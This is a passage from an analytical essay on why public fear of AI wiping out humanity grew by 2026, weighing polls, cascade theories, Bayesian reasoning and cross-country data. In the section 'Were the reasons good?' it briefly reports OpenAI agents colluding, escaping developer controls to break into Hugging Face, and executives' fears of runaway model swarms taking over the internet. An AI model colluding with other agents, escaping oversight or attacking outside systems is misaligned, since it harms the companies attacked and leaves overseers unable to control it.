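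The same article suggests that Elon Musk has a different motive, which is to get rules that would hold back his competitors. That motive would make sense for a company that is already ahead. It fits Anthropic best, since Anthropic has funded a campaign for tougher regulation. It doesn't fit the industry as a whole, because Altman called for a slowdown while Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding a campaign for lighter rules. *Politico*, an article about the poll in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Altman also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026 because of safety. That would be an expensive way to get publicity, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and safety is one of the more flattering reasons to give.

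Townhall blames the executives for what it calls a "sea change" in opinion in less than a year. As evidence, it compares the 63% who now think AI could destroy humanity with a December 2025 poll on an unrelated question, which found people evenly divided about data centers.

### Repetition and copying

Timur Kuran, the economist who studied hidden opposition to governments, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that beliefs can spread through availability cascades. Someone expresses a belief, others repeat it, and it seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. The term comes from the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. This explanation doesn't require people to be drawn to doom or anyone to fund the arguments. In Granovetter's threshold model, by contrast, people can join in without changing their beliefs.

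Lichtenberg applies the idea to Coxon's post and stresses that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. He also describes a related process, the information cascade, in which people copy others because the crowd seems to know more than they do. The crowd's agreement may then be weak evidence for a claim, though the crowd may still be right.

Suppose people take turns saying whether a warning is true, and each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. The first two go by their own evidence. If they agree, the third should agree with them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so they all say the same thing. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two people start afresh.

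Both people in a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the crowd ends up right in 49 of every 58 cases, or about 84%. A million people who agree in this way provide only as much evidence as the first two did, but they are still more likely to be right than wrong.

The polls offer only partial support for an availability cascade about AI. Answers to the Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted question suggest that the idea of existential risk from AI became much easier to call to mind. But YouGov's measure of concern didn't rise, which suggests that the idea didn't come to seem much more plausible.

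Politicians fit the theory better. Dozens of members of Congress spoke up within days of Coxon's post, faster than most of them could have studied the subject, so some were probably following colleagues. Copied beliefs should also collapse easily, because the people who hold them have few reasons of their own. If many of those members go quiet in 2027 without any reassuring news about AI, that would be good evidence that they had been copying.

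### Were the reasons good?

The simplest explanation is that alarming events made people more alarmed. Kommersant links the September poll to events as well as to executives' warnings. It notes that advanced models had already shown they could improve themselves, and that OpenAI's agents had joined forces before breaking into Hugging Face. It also reports Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months, a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

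The break-in removed an objection to one of the several steps in a doom argument, though none of this shows that AI will kill everyone. In 2023, sceptics could say that nobody had seen an AI system escape from its developers' controls and attack another company. By August 2026 they had to argue instead that such escapes would stay small or that companies would learn to prevent them, and they may well be right.

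Warnings from insiders can be evidence in the same way. As Axios points out, staff at the big companies work with models that the public hasn't seen. If they know more about what is coming, their alarm should count for more than an outsider's. But colleagues who talk to each other and read the same internal reports aren't independent witnesses, so their warnings shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. Expertise doesn't always persuade people, either. In AI Impacts' test, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising people's estimates of the risk.

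This explanation fits the summer of 2026 well, because the Observatory's unprompted measure rose before Coxon resigned, but it fits the longer record poorly. Roughly as many Americans were worried in 2015, when no AI system could hold a conversation, as in early 2026. If evidence were the main influence on public concern, concern should have been much lower in 2015 or much higher by 2026.

Liberals and conservatives also saw the same models and incidents, yet concern rose only among liberals. Evidence may have persuaded people who follow AI closely, such as researchers and some politicians, more than it persuaded the public. Amodei may be an example, since he changed his mind about slowing down as the models improved.

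### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true

Even if doom arguments spread only because people enjoy stories about the apocalypse, that wouldn't settle whether AI is going to kill everyone. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. For example, a well-funded school campaign frightened many people into believing that smoking causes cancer, which is true.

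The origin of a belief does matter to someone who holds it because many others do. Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then notices that millions of people are worried. He thinks that this much worry would have a 60% chance of arising if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't, so he raises his estimate to (0.05 × 0.6)/(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 14%. Later he reads Landau-Taylor and decides that an appetite for ruin would have given the worry a 60% chance of arising whether or not the danger was real. The worry is then no longer evidence of danger, and he should go back to 5%.

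He shouldn't go below 5%, because he has learned nothing new about AI. To go lower, he would need an argument about AI itself or a reason to think that people worry less about real dangers than about imaginary ones. Landau-Taylor accepts this, and writes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the pattern.

Sceptics' beliefs have causes too. An investor in AI companies may doubt the danger because it would be bad for business, and a voter may doubt it because President Trump called it a hoax. Anyone who thinks Coefficient Giving's grants refute the doom arguments should also think that such facts refute scepticism, and vice versa.

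### Timing, parties and countries

The explanations differ most in which groups they imply will be worried. In Politico's poll, majorities of both Harris and Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The day before the results came out, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington (Common Dreams). An explanation has to account for this breadth of concern and the gap that has opened between liberals and conservatives since 2023.

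The same poll found similar levels of concern across Western countries. In the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX. Americans stand out only in how many answered "almost certain": 17%, against a six-country average of 12% and an average of about 11% in the other five. Since the fear is nearly as common in Spain, American election spending and party politics can't explain much of it.

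China seems to be different, though the main evidence is the 2024 survey of students at two universities. Landau-Taylor's theory predicts such a contrast because he thinks the appetite for ruin is Western. But China also differs from the West in its media, politics and recent economic growth. A better test would be to ask Politico's question in Japan and South Korea, which are rich, democratic and not Western. If people there were as worried as Spaniards, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

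The ratings below are my own judgements from this evidence.

| Explanation | Timing | Reach across parties | Difference between countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| appetite for ruin | poor, because it has supposedly been there since 1918 | good, because both sides share the culture | good, if the Chinese students are typical |
| selection of arguments | fair for slow growth among specialists, poor for September 2026 | makes no clear prediction | fair, because much of the specialist debate is in English |
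| organised promotion | fair, because funding grew quickly, though it may have followed the alarm | fair, because campaigners court both parties | unclear without figures on campaigning in each country |
| marketing | poor, because the motive is older than the change | makes no clear prediction | unclear, because the same companies sell across the West but not in China |
| availability cascade | good for politicians' statements in September 2026, poor for YouGov's steady figures | fair, though most of the politicians who spoke up first were Democrats | good, because China's media are largely separate |
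| events and evidence | good for the summer of 2026, poor for 2015 | good for the shared concern, poor for the growing gap | good for the similar Western figures, unclear for China, where the students answered before the 2026 incidents |
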